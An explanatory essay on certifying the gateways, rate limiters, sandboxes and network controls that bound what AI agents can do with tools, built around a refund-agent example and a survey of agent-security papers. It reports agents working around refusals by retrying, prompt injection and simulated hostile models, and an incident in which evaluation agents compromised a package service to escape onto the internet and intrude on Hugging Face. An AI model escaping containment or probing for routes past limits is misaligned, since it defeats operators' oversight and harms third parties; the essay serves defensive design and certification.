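# Certifying the software and hardware that limit what AI systems can do with their tools

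## What stands between an AI system and its tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to pursue a goal. It can look up an order, send a message, run code or move money, and it chooses each step itself instead of following a fixed script. People who deploy agents want to limit the combined effect of those steps. They can train or instruct the model to stay within bounds. They can also put ordinary components around the model, such as gateways, rate limiters and network controls, which block an action whatever the model writes. Such a component is a relied-on safeguard if its failure would let the agent exceed a stated safety limit.

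Aircraft, chemical plants and smart cards all depend on parts like this, and each industry has its own way of certifying them. It is not yet clear which of these methods suits a component that has to limit what an AI system can do.

The example throughout is a refund agent that an online shop runs for its customers. It may pay out at most $1,000 a day, make at most ten refunds an hour, and connect only to the payments service's network address.

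Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses much the same example in *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026). He argues that prompting and steering raise an agent's success rate but cannot guarantee a limit, because a guarantee would have to remove the flexibility that makes an agent useful. He wants a deterministic layer outside the agent. If that layer enforces a rule that no refund may exceed the purchase price and no order may be refunded twice, anyone can work out the most the agent could pay, and no customer message can change that amount, however cleverly it is worded. AWS sells such a layer and so has a commercial interest in the argument, though the argument would apply to anyone's.

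### The path of one refund

Suppose a customer reports that a $62 kettle arrived cracked, and the model concludes that the shop should refund it. No money moves at that point. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a model never runs anything on its own: it emits a structured request, and other code carries out the operation. The usual format for requests to business tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and which is now the de facto standard, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. In the July 2026 version, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, the core of the refund request would look like this:

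```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "A-4471", "amount": 62.00 }
  }
}
```

That message comes from the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, passes on its tool requests and returns the results. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the program takes the tool's name, the request's identifier and the arguments from the model's output, then runs the matching tool. For the refund agent, the harness sends the request to a gateway instead of running the tool itself. The harness is a poor place to write the refund limits because developers have reason to keep changing it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* observes that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve.

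Every tool request must pass through the tool gateway, a service that can allow, change or refuse it. (Security engineers use the term "reference monitor" for a checker that is always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify.) The gateway checks that the request is well formed, establishes which agent sent it, and sends it to a policy engine, which decides from written rules whether to allow it. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* presents an open-source design in which the gateway returns an error and runs nothing if the policy engine refuses the request. In this design, an approved request joins a queue along with a key that identifies it. If the connection drops and the harness sends the kettle request again, the payments side needs a way to recognise the repeat, such as this key, to avoid paying the customer twice, for a total of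 $124.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, sets the order of the checks: a list of forbidden tools, a list of permitted tools, human approval for sensitive tools, and a rate limit. It also requires every component to fail closed, which means blocking actions when the safeguard stops working. By default, though, an empty list of permitted tools permits every tool and no rate limit is set, so engineers have to set both before either restrains the agent.

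A written rule can also be correct but too narrow. The policy that Brooker prints allows a refund when the requester is the refund agent and the amount is below 500. Because the policy applies to each request separately, it allows three refunds of $499, which total $1,497. Enforcing the daily cap therefore requires a rate limiter, a component that keeps a running total and caps how many actions, or how much money or data, may pass in a given time. The refund agent needs one limiter for the number of refunds and another for the total dollar amount.

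Once a request passes these checks, a credential broker adds the shop's real key to the payments service just before the request is sent. In Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from AWS, the agent holds a placeholder, and the network gateway replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. An agent that prints its own settings finds only the placeholder, according to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*.

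These controls work only if the agent has no other way to reach the payments service. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what code run by the AI system can read, change or contact, and an egress control restricts which outside addresses that code can reach. Two settings enforce the refund agent's network limit. One lets the sandbox reach only the gateway, and the other lets the gateway reach only the payments service. The harness also needs a connection to the model, which is one reason to run it outside the sandbox. Anthropic does this in its hosted agent service, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* reports that the service also keeps credentials out of the sandbox.

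When a tool runs on the model provider's own servers, its requests don't pass through the shop's gateway or egress control. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of web search, where Anthropic runs the search and returns the results in the same response. To keep the AI system from using such a tool to reach sites that the network limit blocks, the shop has to switch the tool off.

The last component is the log. Microsoft requires an audit record for every decision, including refusals. A plain log doesn't block anything, but it lets people check afterwards whether the limits held. Strands Box also uses its log to enforce limits. All its checkpoints write to one event history, which the policy engine checks, so a rule can cap a payments service at $100 a day or block outbound web requests once the agent has read a customer file. This makes the history itself a safeguard, which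 gaps can weaken. Help Net Security notes that the history omits reads of files that the user grants to the agent directly, so no rule can take account of them.

In a typical cloud deployment the parts sit roughly as follows.

| Part | Where it runs | Software or hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Application server, outside the sandbox | Software |
| Tool gateway and policy engine | Separate service under the shop's control | Software |
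| Rate limiter | Inside the gateway, with its counters in a shared database | Software |
| Credential broker | In or beside the gateway | Software; the keys may sit in a dedicated hardware module |
| Sandbox | Operating system or virtual-machine layer of the host | Software that leans on the processor's memory protection |
| Egress control | Host or network firewall | Software, sometimes on dedicated network equipment |
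| Log | Storage that the agent cannot write to directly | Software |

Code enforces almost all the limits on an AI agent. A hardware watchdog, a separate device that halts a system when the system's signals go wrong, can serve as a backup.

### What the rate limiter guarantees

Many rate limiters use a method from network engineering called the token bucket. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at a steady rate *r*, and any overflow is lost. Each action uses up one token. When the bucket is empty, the limiter refuses or delays the action. Over any period of length *t*, the number of actions N(t) obeys

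N(t) ≤ b + rt.

The proof counts tokens. Every action uses one, and the only tokens available are the ones in the bucket at the start, at most *b*, and the ones that arrive during the period, at most *rt*. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves the bound for a bucket that starts full. *Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, 1997), an internet standard for network traffic, applies the same bound to all time periods and requires the regulator that smooths traffic to start with a full bucket.

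Suppose an engineer has to enforce a limit of ten refunds an hour and sets b = 10 and r = 10 an hour. The bound for the first hour is 10 + 10 × 1 = 20, and the agent can reach it. If the agent makes ten refunds at 9:00, it empties the bucket. A new token then arrives every six minutes, which allows an eleventh refund at 9:06, a twelfth at 9:12 and a twentieth at 10:00. The agent has made twice as many refunds as the limit allows, even though the limiter worked correctly. The same thing can happen after any hour without refunds, because the bucket refills.

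To allow no more than ten refunds in any one-hour period, the settings must satisfy b + r ≤ 10. With b = 1 and r = 9, the agent can make at most one refund every six minutes and forty seconds and can't catch up after a lull. With b = 5 and r = 5, it can handle a small rush but then drops to five refunds an hour. A sliding window, the method in Microsoft's draft, avoids this trade-off by counting the refunds made in the past sixty minutes and refusing an eleventh. The limiter has to store the time of each recent refund, which takes little memory for ten refunds.

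The dollar cap has the same problem. A bucket of $1,000 that refills at $1,000 a day lets the agent spend up to $2,000 in the first 24 hours. A counter that resets at midnight lets it spend $1,000 at 23:59 and another $1,000 at 00:01. Whether that breaks the limit depends on what "a day" means, which nobody has yet defined. Such mistakes are common. In the design that InfoQ presents, the text allows infrastructure changes from 09:00 to 17:00 UTC, but the code below it uses New York time.

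Even a well-chosen limit may not be strictly enforced. AWS's *Throttle requests to your HTTP APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes a token-bucket limiter in a commercial gateway and warns customers to treat its limits as "targets rather than guaranteed request ceilings". AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* extends the warning to quotas, which a shop might use to build a daily cap. A limiter spread over several machines can overshoot. Under a $1,000 daily cap, for example, two copies both read that the agent has paid out $950, each approves a $50 refund, and the day's total is $1,050. Overshooting hardly matters when the limit is meant to protect a website from overload.

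MCP requires servers to rate-limit tool calls, and every design above could claim to do so. Since the 2026 version, gateways can rate-limit a request from its headers without reading its body. If the headers and body disagree, the limiter could count one action while the tool performs another, so the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises developers to reject such requests.

### Accident and adversary

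Safety concerns harm from error or accident, while security concerns harm from an adversary. InfoQ gives an example of each. In the safety example, an agent told to cut costs mistakes an idle standby data centre for unused capacity and shuts it down, and the loss becomes apparent only when the main site fails. In the security example, somebody compromises an agent's identity and uses it to copy out secrets. For the refund agent, the accident might be a misplaced decimal point that turns $62 into $6,200, and the attack might be a complaint letter containing hidden instructions to the model.

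Safety engineers want to know how often a flaw will cause trouble in normal operation, while security evaluators assume that someone will go looking for it. So evaluators are not much reassured to learn that a flaw rarely causes trouble in normal use.

An agent fits neither picture neatly. Brooker (2026) describes agents as "persistent problem solvers" that work around obstacles, and says this is why they need an outside policy. MCP encourages this persistence, because the harness should pass tool errors, such as a value out of range, back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. Suppose the shop owes a customer $600 and the gateway refuses the refund because the limit is $500. An obvious next attempt is two refunds of $300. Nobody means any harm, but the sequence of attempts looks much like an intruder searching for a way in. Strands Box reports which rule stopped the agent.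 This helps a cooperative agent wait until the action is allowed, but it would equally help an agent that was looking for a way around the rule.

An AI agent can hit a flaw in a relied-on safeguard without bad luck or malice, just by trying things until one works. Evaluators may therefore greatly underestimate how often customers' ordinary requests would hit that flaw, and there may be no attacker whose skill and motives they could study instead.

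### What a certificate is

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines certification as third-party attestation. A body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user issues a statement that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, process, service, system or person. If a provider makes the same statement about its own product, the statement is called a declaration. ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO publishes standards but does not certify anything. Outside certification bodies do that, and accreditation bodies vouch for their competence.

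The evidence comes from testing, inspection and audit. A reviewer considers whether it is adequate, and the certification body then decides whether to certify. The body's statement covers only what is within its scope. The body repeats its checks to keep the statement valid, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the certified object no longer meets the requirements. According to ISO/IEC, such a statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

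Certification shows only that the specified requirements are met. An evaluator could test the shop's rate limiter, find that it implements a token bucket with b = 10 and r = 10 without defects, and truthfully certify it against that requirement, yet the agent could still make twenty refunds in an hour. A certificate may also cover something other than the limiter. The best-known certificates, such as those for ISO 9001 and the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, cover management systems, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), so a company can honestly hold one and run that same limiter.

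Certification specialists disagree about what to certify, what to require and what evidence to accept when a safeguard will be relied on. Functional safety engineers, whose discipline underlies industrial shutdown systems, would give each safeguard a target failure rate and prescribe development methods to match. Aviation has a precedent for certifying a simple monitor that can overrule a complex component, while leaving the complex component uncertified. Security evaluators would judge a safeguard by how well it resists a skilled attacker. Formal verification specialists want a machine-checked proof that the code cannot break the stated rule. Advocates of safety cases argue that no component means much alone, so they ask for a structured argument about the whole deployment. Commercial auditors already offer reports and public scores that buyers can request.

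## Which parts have to be trusted

The refund agent depends on more than six components, and few shops could afford to have them all certified to the same standard. Shops need a way to tell which components the agent's limits depend on.

James Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force in 1972. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would run hostile programs on it. Anderson proposed using a reference monitor instead of inspecting those programs. The monitor checks every attempt to reach data against a record of what each user may do. He required that nobody can tamper with it, that no program can reach the data without invoking it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

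For an AI agent, the model takes the place of the hostile program and the tool gateway takes the place of the monitor. Meeting the conditions then depends on parts that may not look like checkers. If the agent can read a settings file containing a copy of the payments key, it can pay customers without invoking the gateway, so whatever guards the key matters as much as the gateway does. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its policy engine in the same process as the agents. Any code in that process could tamper with the policy engine, so all of it has to be trusted.

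### The reliance test

Anderson's conditions suggest a test for any part of a deployment. A part is a relied-on safeguard for a limit if the agent could exceed that limit when the part fails or turns hostile in the most damaging way, even though every other part works to its specification. The test assumes that the model may request anything. All such parts together make up the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a security property to hold.

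Both conditions in "fails or turns hostile" are needed. A rate limiter that crashes and fails closed blocks every refund, which annoys customers but keeps refunds under the cap. If it keeps running but miscounts, it can let refunds exceed the cap.

Here is the test applied to the refund agent's two caps and its network limit.

| Part | Suppose it fails or turns hostile | Relied on for |
|---|---|---|
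| Model | It requests refund after refund, and the gateway refuses all those past the caps | None of the limits |
| Harness | It has no payments key, but it has its own network connection and could contact other addresses | Network limit |
| Tool gateway and policy engine | They approve everything | Both refund caps |
| Rate limiter | It miscounts | Both refund caps |
| Counter store | It forgets earlier refunds | Both refund caps |
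| Clock | It runs fast, so old refunds drop out of the count too soon | Both refund caps |
| Credential broker | It attaches the real key to requests that nobody approved | Both refund caps |
| Sandbox | The agent's code gets out onto the host | Network limit, and the caps too if the gateway or keys share that host |
| Egress control | It lets any connection through | Network limit |
| Identity provider | It gives one agent several names | Both refund caps, if the limiter counts by name |
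| Policy files | Someone changes 1,000 to 10,000 | Every limit written in them |
| Update channel | It delivers an altered version of any part above | All three limits |
| Shared package cache | It supplies altered code to the gateway, or relays traffic to the outside | All three limits |
| Payments service | It pays one approved refund twice | Both refund caps |
| Operating system under the gateway | It alters the gateway's memory | Both refund caps |
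| Plain log | It loses entries | None, unless the policy engine reads it |

The harness runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's egress control does not cover it. A firewall rule could let the harness connect only to the gateway and the model provider. But if the harness also chooses which of the provider's own tools are switched on, an altered harness could turn web search back on. The firewall would not block this, because the traffic would look like ordinary traffic to the provider.

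Engineers can also change the design so that a part no longer has to be trusted. If the limiter allows $1,000 in refunds a day for each agent name, an agent that gets three names from the identity provider can refund $3,000. The limiter can avoid relying on the identity provider by counting all the money that leaves the shop's payments account, because extra names then don't raise the limit.

### Testing with a hostile model

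Muruaga (2026) tested something close to the first row of the table, the one a sceptic would doubt. In *Bounded Agents*, he simulated a compromised model by inserting an attacker's tool call after the model's first legitimate one, using 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases without his gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. The gateway's decisions did not depend on the model's good behaviour, so the model can stay outside the trusted computing base for blocking such attempts.

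Limits on tool use can't enforce every property. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, Muruaga's rules blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks, but 60.4 per cent of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm still worked. Each of those used a single action that the agent had permission to take. The refund agent has the same gap. Its limit would stop a hostile model from paying out more than $1,000 a day, but the model could still pay that amount to people who never bought anything.

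The same experiments show how much security depends on the policy file. Muruaga wrote the rules as pairs of actions that an agent may not combine, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. When he deleted one pair and left the gateway's code unchanged, the success rate of data-stealing attacks on InjecAgent rose from zero to 39.9 per cent. A certifier who examined only the code would have given both configurations the same verdict. The problem becomes harder once customers edit the rules themselves.

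### Four gateways and one limit

Suppose the shop runs four copies of the gateway, so that refunds continue when one crashes, and each copy keeps its own counter. Each allows $1,000 a day and ten refunds an hour. If requests are spread evenly across the copies, the agent can pay out $4,000 a day and make 40 refunds an hour. In general, *n* copies with separate counters allow *n* times the limit. An evaluator who tested only one copy would not find the problem.

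The shop could give each copy of the gateway a quarter of the allowance. This keeps the total at $1,000, but no copy can approve a $300 refund, even if the agent has paid nobody that day. Cloud platforms also often start extra copies when traffic rises, and a fifth copy with its own $250 would raise the total to $1,250. The shop therefore has to trust the program that decides how many copies to run, and the people who maintain that program probably don't know that the limit depends on it.

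A shared counter is better, provided that it follows an exact rule. Let *L* be the cap and *R* the amount that the limiter has reserved so far today. When a request for *x* dollars arrives, the limiter checks whether

R + x ≤ L

and, if so, adds *x* to *R* in the same indivisible step. It returns *x* to the allowance only if the refund certainly has not happened and never will. If *P* is the amount that the payments service has actually paid today, then

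P ≤ R ≤ L.

The right-hand inequality holds because the limiter never takes *R* past *L*. The left-hand one holds because every payment has a reservation behind it.

The proof's assumptions show which parts have to be trusted. The counter store has to make the check and the addition indivisible, or two gateways can read the same total and both approve. The broker and the network controls have to block any route to the payments service that avoids the gateway, or a payment could be made without a reservation. The clock has to be right because it determines what counts as "today". The limiter relies on the payments service to report whether a refund has happened, so those reports also have to be right.

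That last assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose *R* stands at $938 when the agent refunds the $62 kettle, which takes *R* to $1,000. The payments service pays the customer, but its reply gets lost. If the limiter treats the missing reply as a failed payment and lowers *R* back to $938, the agent can make another $62 refund, bringing the day's actual total to $1,062. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes an authorisation system built around this problem. The system keeps the money reserved while the outcome is unknown. It releases the money only once it has evidence that the action had no effect and has made sure that a delayed copy of the request can't still arrive.

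Tong and colleagues tested this against real outside services, including the payments company Stripe. In 80 runs with cancellations, crashes and competing requests, no action happened twice. This is encouraging, but 80 runs is a small sample, and the result holds only for services that keep a durable record of each request's outcome. The strictest configuration also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 35 to 44 percentage points.

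Tong and colleagues are unusual in naming both the quota store and the source of time as parts that must be trusted. An everyday accident with either can let an agent exceed its limits. If an administrator restores the quota store at noon from last night's backup, the store loses its record of the $700 that the agent refunded that morning, and the agent can pay out another $1,000. If the clock jumps forward an hour, every recent refund looks more than sixty minutes old, so the agent can make ten more at once. If the clock jumped forward an hour every minute, the agent could make 600 refunds in a real hour.

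In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) sent a million identical requests through 64 parallel workers and saw no action carried out twice. He ran the test on one machine, with a single process and a local record, and it is good evidence that an indivisible update works in that setting. It doesn't show what happens when the record is spread over several data centres, a problem Tong and colleagues explicitly set aside.

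### How a part becomes relied on without changing

The test so far assumes that only one part fails at a time, which can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the payments service also lets the shop cap its account at $1,000 a day. If either the gateway's limiter or the service's cap fails, the other still holds. Each part passes the test on its own, but the limit depends on at least one of them working. Safety engineers call a smallest combination of failures that causes the harm a minimal cut set, which here consists of the failure of both the limiter and the cap.

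If the shop then moves to a cheaper payments company that offers no account cap, a failure of the limiter alone is enough to break the limit, even though the limiter's code hasn't changed.

This is roughly what happened with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the machine was in a dangerous state. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of it carried over from earlier machines.

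After the Therac-25 accidents, a physicist in Chicago found one of the same software errors in his hospital's Therac-20. When new students practised on that machine, fuses and circuit breakers kept tripping. The hardware had been catching the error, though users had seen the tripping as a nuisance. The Therac-25 lacked this hardware protection.

AECL had done a safety analysis in 1983, but it left out errors in the software's design on the ground that testing had reduced them. The older code's years of use, which must have seemed reassuring, showed only that the software and the interlocks together had not hurt anyone. Similarly, if a rate limiter has run for years behind a payment company's own cap, the clean record reflects both, and an evaluator should give the limiter little credit for it until somebody finds out how often the company's cap took effect.

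A second safeguard also must not fail for the same reasons as the first. If the gateway's limiter and the account cap both read the same wrong currency setting, one mistake defeats both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is harder to say whether engineers can multiply the small failure rates of independent layers together, particularly when an AI system is looking for a way through.

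### Why designers draw different boundaries

Papers on agent security disagree about what belongs in the trusted computing base, which suggests that the reliance test is not routine. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) propose a design called Trinity, which treats the model as an untrusted source of suggestions and allows no language models in the enforcement parts. By contrast, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) count the model's weights among the trusted parts in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents.

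| Source | Trusted parts | What they are meant to protect | Language model among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and Vu (Trinity) | Request parser, policy engine, data-flow labeller, tool adapters, append-only log | No forbidden action or data transfer goes ahead | No, by rule |
| Muruaga (Bounded Agents) | Identity provider, policy decision point, gateway, signed policy, approval service, audit store | The agent stays within its delegated scope, budget and permitted combinations | No |
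| Zou and colleagues (AgentKernel) | Identity registry, security kernel, three adapters, operating-system hooks, cryptography, and the logic of four layers of defence | Rules on identity, inputs, memory and actions | Yes, as classifiers |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun (attack-surface survey) | Model weights and system prompt, sandboxes and validators, secret storage, document index | Security of the whole system, including the agent's behaviour | Yes, the agent's own model |
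| Fatmi (Faramesh) | Component that puts requests in standard form, decision engine, log | No action runs without authorisation | No |
| Tong and colleagues (AID-Guard) | Approval and signing services, context checks, quota store and clock, component that holds the credentials | One approval produces at most one action | No |

Much of the disagreement between the lists arises because they protect different properties. Bhattarai and Vu promise only that the agent can't carry out an action that the policy forbids. Altered weights would change the model's requests, but the policy engine would still block the forbidden ones. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want the agent to keep pursuing its proper goals, which altered weights threaten. Their survey also calls the model an "untrusted code generator." That description can be reconciled with their concern for the weights if the weights must be protected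 from tampering and the model's output must be checked before it is run, even when the weights are intact.

So the refund agent's trusted computing base depends on the guarantee. The model is outside it for "no more than $1,000 a day" but inside it for "refunds only to customers who are owed one", unless something else checks what each customer is owed.

Zou and colleagues don't name AgentKernel's classifiers in their formal list of trusted parts, but their design principles put the logic of all four defence layers inside the trusted computing base. Two of those layers contain a language model. One screens incoming text for attempts to manipulate the agent. The other judges whether an unusual action fits the user's goal when fixed rules haven't settled the question.

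Such a classifier has to be trusted only if it can approve actions that the rules would otherwise stop. If fixed rules have already checked that a refund is within the caps, and the classifier can only add a refusal, the worst it can do is block too much, so it can sit in front of the limit without being trusted. If it can approve a $5,000 refund that the rules would otherwise have held for a person, its mistakes break the limit. The evaluator then has to assess a part that relies on statistical judgement, and Zou and colleagues concede that an adversary who understands the classifier's blind spots could exploit them. Such a part can't meet Anderson's condition that people be able to analyse and test the monitor completely. Bhattarai and Vu would keep language models out for this reason, and they seem right for a hard numerical limit.

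Faramesh's trusted computing base omits the executor, the program that performs actions. Fatmi leaves the tools outside the base but assumes that the endpoints that carry out actions will enforce the decision engine's decisions. When he tested attempts to bypass the engine, the executor rejected the requests that lacked a valid approval. A hostile executor could perform those requests anyway, so by the reliance test the executor belongs in the trusted computing base.

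Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid approval, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means about seven attempts in every 10,000 ran unapproved. He attributes the gap to faults that his test program injected on purpose. That may well be right, but the figure still seems inconsistent with the claim that nothing can bypass the engine.

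The lists of trusted parts also differ in how far down the system they go. Zou and colleagues include part of the operating system, Tong and colleagues assume a trustworthy host, and Bhattarai and Vu list only the software that runs on the host. None of the six lists includes the channel that delivers software updates, though whoever controls that channel can replace everything on the list.

A buyer therefore learns very little from a phrase such as "verified trusted computing base" until somebody states the limit. The limit has to come first, then the list of trusted parts, then the choice of evidence. A gateway vendor can take responsibility for only some of those parts. The shop supplies the clock, the counter store and the firewall rules, so the certificate has to state assumptions of use about them, which are conditions that a user must meet for the certified claims to hold. The $1,000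 cap depends on those assumptions at least as much as on the gateway's code.

### Richer rules need more trusted code

Useful rules lengthen the list of parts that have to be trusted. AWS acknowledges this trade-off for Strands Box, saying that a richer policy needs more trusted code.

The refund agent shows how the number of trusted parts grows. A rule that no single refund may exceed $500 needs only a gateway that can read the amount and compare it with the limit. A cap of $1,000 a day also needs a counter store, a clock and accurate replies from the payments service. A rule that no customer may have more than two refunds a year adds the customer database and whatever determines whether two accounts belong to the same person. A rule that the agent may refund only genuine complaints in practice needs a person or another language model to judge them.

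Each rule prevents losses that the previous one would allow, but is harder to check. For example, the Strands Box rule forbids outbound web requests after the agent has read a customer file. A gateway that monitors only web requests cannot enforce this rule. The file checkpoint must report every read, the event history must keep the report, and the network checkpoint must check that history before allowing a request, so a failure in any of the three can break the rule.

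One sensible response is to separate the limits that must never fail from the rules that improve the agent's behaviour. A small component with no code for handling complaints can enforce the $1,000 cap. The more complex rules can run before it and refuse requests, but not approve them. A small component is also easier to verify with machine-checked proof, which takes much more work as code grows. If the more complex rules fail, the cap still limits the shop's loss to $1,000 a day.

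### The package service that was part of the boundary

The most serious recent failure of this kind happened at OpenAI in July 2026 and centred on a part that nobody had treated as a safeguard.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the intended design. To measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, the company ran them as agents in isolated containers, one for each run. It controlled the containers' network access separately from the containers themselves. Many tasks needed software packages, and downloading those from public registries would have meant opening the network, so the containers fetched them from an internal service, a copy of the commercial product Artifactory. OpenAI meant this to let agents install what they needed while reducing direct outside access and improving reliability.

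The agents compromised the package service and used it to reach the public internet.

OpenAI dates the earliest access of this kind to May 26. On July 5, after the service had gone down, responders found signs of the compromise and took the service offline. They brought a rebuilt version online on July 6, cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13, the agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

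Certifying the obvious safeguard is not enough. On July 9 an agent tried to reach the internet directly, and the outbound network controls blocked the attempt as intended. Even if a laboratory had thoroughly tested and certified those controls, the limit would still have failed.

The reliance test would have shown, before any of this happened, that the package service had to be trusted. Every container could talk to the service, and the service could fetch from the outside world, so if it were compromised, a container could reach whatever the service could reach. This follows from the service's position in the network, whether or not anyone knows of a flaw in Artifactory.

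The repairs in early July suggest that responders still saw the service as a faulty service rather than as part of the boundary. They removed a shared credential, blocked particular weak points and restricted the requests that agents could make. These repairs were reasonable, but they left the service in place. On July 20 OpenAI blocked the containers' access to it, and later removed it from that environment.

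OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It wants several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, spread across prevention, detection and mitigation. Its changes follow from that:

- High-risk workloads may not have internet access either directly or through another service.
- Model-written code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which separate it more strongly from the host.
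- One set of network controls works at the sandbox and another at the level of the whole cluster, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from altering its own network boundary.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach.
- Its own models will regularly attack the environment to see whether the boundary still holds.

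The rule about access through another service may matter most. If two seemingly independent firewalls make an exception for the same package service, an attacker who compromises that service can get traffic past both, and adding a third firewall with the same exception would not help.

This is a company's account of its own failure, although outside advisers validated key findings. The evaluations ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do such a thing. But it shows that agents can find a part that the system relies on and that their operators have missed.

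No certificate for a gateway could have closed this gap, because somebody first has to know which routes exist. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only a declared list of credentials, endpoints and network paths, which the system's operator has to keep up to date. Their software checks that the listed routes go through the gateway but does not look for unlisted ones.

### "Safety component" in the EU AI Act

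The EU's AI Act has a term that seems to fit such parts. Article 3(14), as adopted in 2024, defines a "safety component" as a component of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function for that product or system, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The second half of the definition is close to the reliance test. The EU has since amended the Act, so readers who rely on this wording should check the current consolidated text.

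The 2024 definition does not require the component itself to use AI. A gateway made of ordinary code could therefore qualify if it keeps an AI system from doing physical harm, for instance by limiting how fast an agent may open valves in a water plant. It is less clear that the refund gateway qualifies, because it protects money, and a refund paid in error may not endanger "property" in the sense the Act intends.

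The Act's high-risk duties apply to AI systems that serve as safety components of certain regulated products, or of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. The Act describes an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. A policy engine that compares a refund with $1,000 only executes such a rule. So an ordinary gateway can meet the Act's definition of a safety component without carrying the duties of a high-risk AI system. That could change if the vendor added a classifier like those in AgentKernel.

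The gateway can still come under scrutiny indirectly. If the agent behind it is a high-risk AI system, the agent's provider must manage risk and ensure robustness and cybersecurity for the whole system, including the gateway. Article 25 also requires the provider to have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and components, so that it gets the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are largely exempt. Strands Box is open source, and so are many of the packages inside commercial gateways, so the deployer has to find out for itself how far it can trust them.

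## The case for safety integrity levels

Once an organization knows which parts its limits depend on, it has to decide how carefully to build and check each one. Functional safety engineers, who design systems such as emergency shutdowns for chemical plants, hold that the care should match the risk. If a safeguard's failure could kill people, its makers should use the strictest methods and have outsiders check the result. They should do much less when a failure would cost a few hundred dollars, because the money is better spent on safeguards that matter more.

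The basic standard for safety integrity levels (SILs) is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in the late 1990s. It grades safety functions from SIL 1 up to SIL 4, and each level combines a target failure rate with required development methods. According to Ladkin (2008), the British Health and Safety Executive uses the standard to judge whether a system's risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) explains that outside bodies such as the TÜV inspection companies often assess products against the standard.

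### From the hazard to the safety function

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, sets out a life cycle that starts with the possible harm. Engineers define the scope, analyse hazards and risks, write the overall safety requirements, and only then assign those requirements to particular systems. Design follows, then installation, validation, operation, modification and finally decommissioning. An organisation that begins by buying a gateway with a SIL 3 label has skipped the hazard analysis and the safety requirements.

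For the refund agent, the hazard is that more than $1,000 leaves the shop's account in a day. If the account holds $50,000 and a confused or hostile model could empty it before anyone noticed, the loss beyond the cap would be $49,000. IEC 61508 is mainly about harm to people and the environment, but IEC accepts that failures can also have serious economic effects and lets companies use the standard to protect equipment or products. Refund money is at the edge of that scope, so the shop would be using the method outside its main purpose.

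Before adding a safeguard, engineers try to remove the hazard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reprints the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the usual order of preference: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The shop could keep its refund money in a separate account and top it up to $1,000 at midnight. If the payments service refuses overdrafts, an agent that gets past every check still can't pay out more than the account holds. This costs little, but the shop then relies on the top-up program as a safeguard. If that program adds $1,000 each night instead of topping up *to* $1,000, unspent money accumulates and the agent can pay out more.

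If the hazard remains, the engineers specify a safety function, an action that keeps the system in a safe state or returns it to one. Here it would be "refuse any refund that would take the day's total above $1,000". Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change* describes two kinds of requirement for a safety function: what it must do, and how likely it must be to do it satisfactorily. The hazard analysis determines the first, and the risk assessment determines the second.

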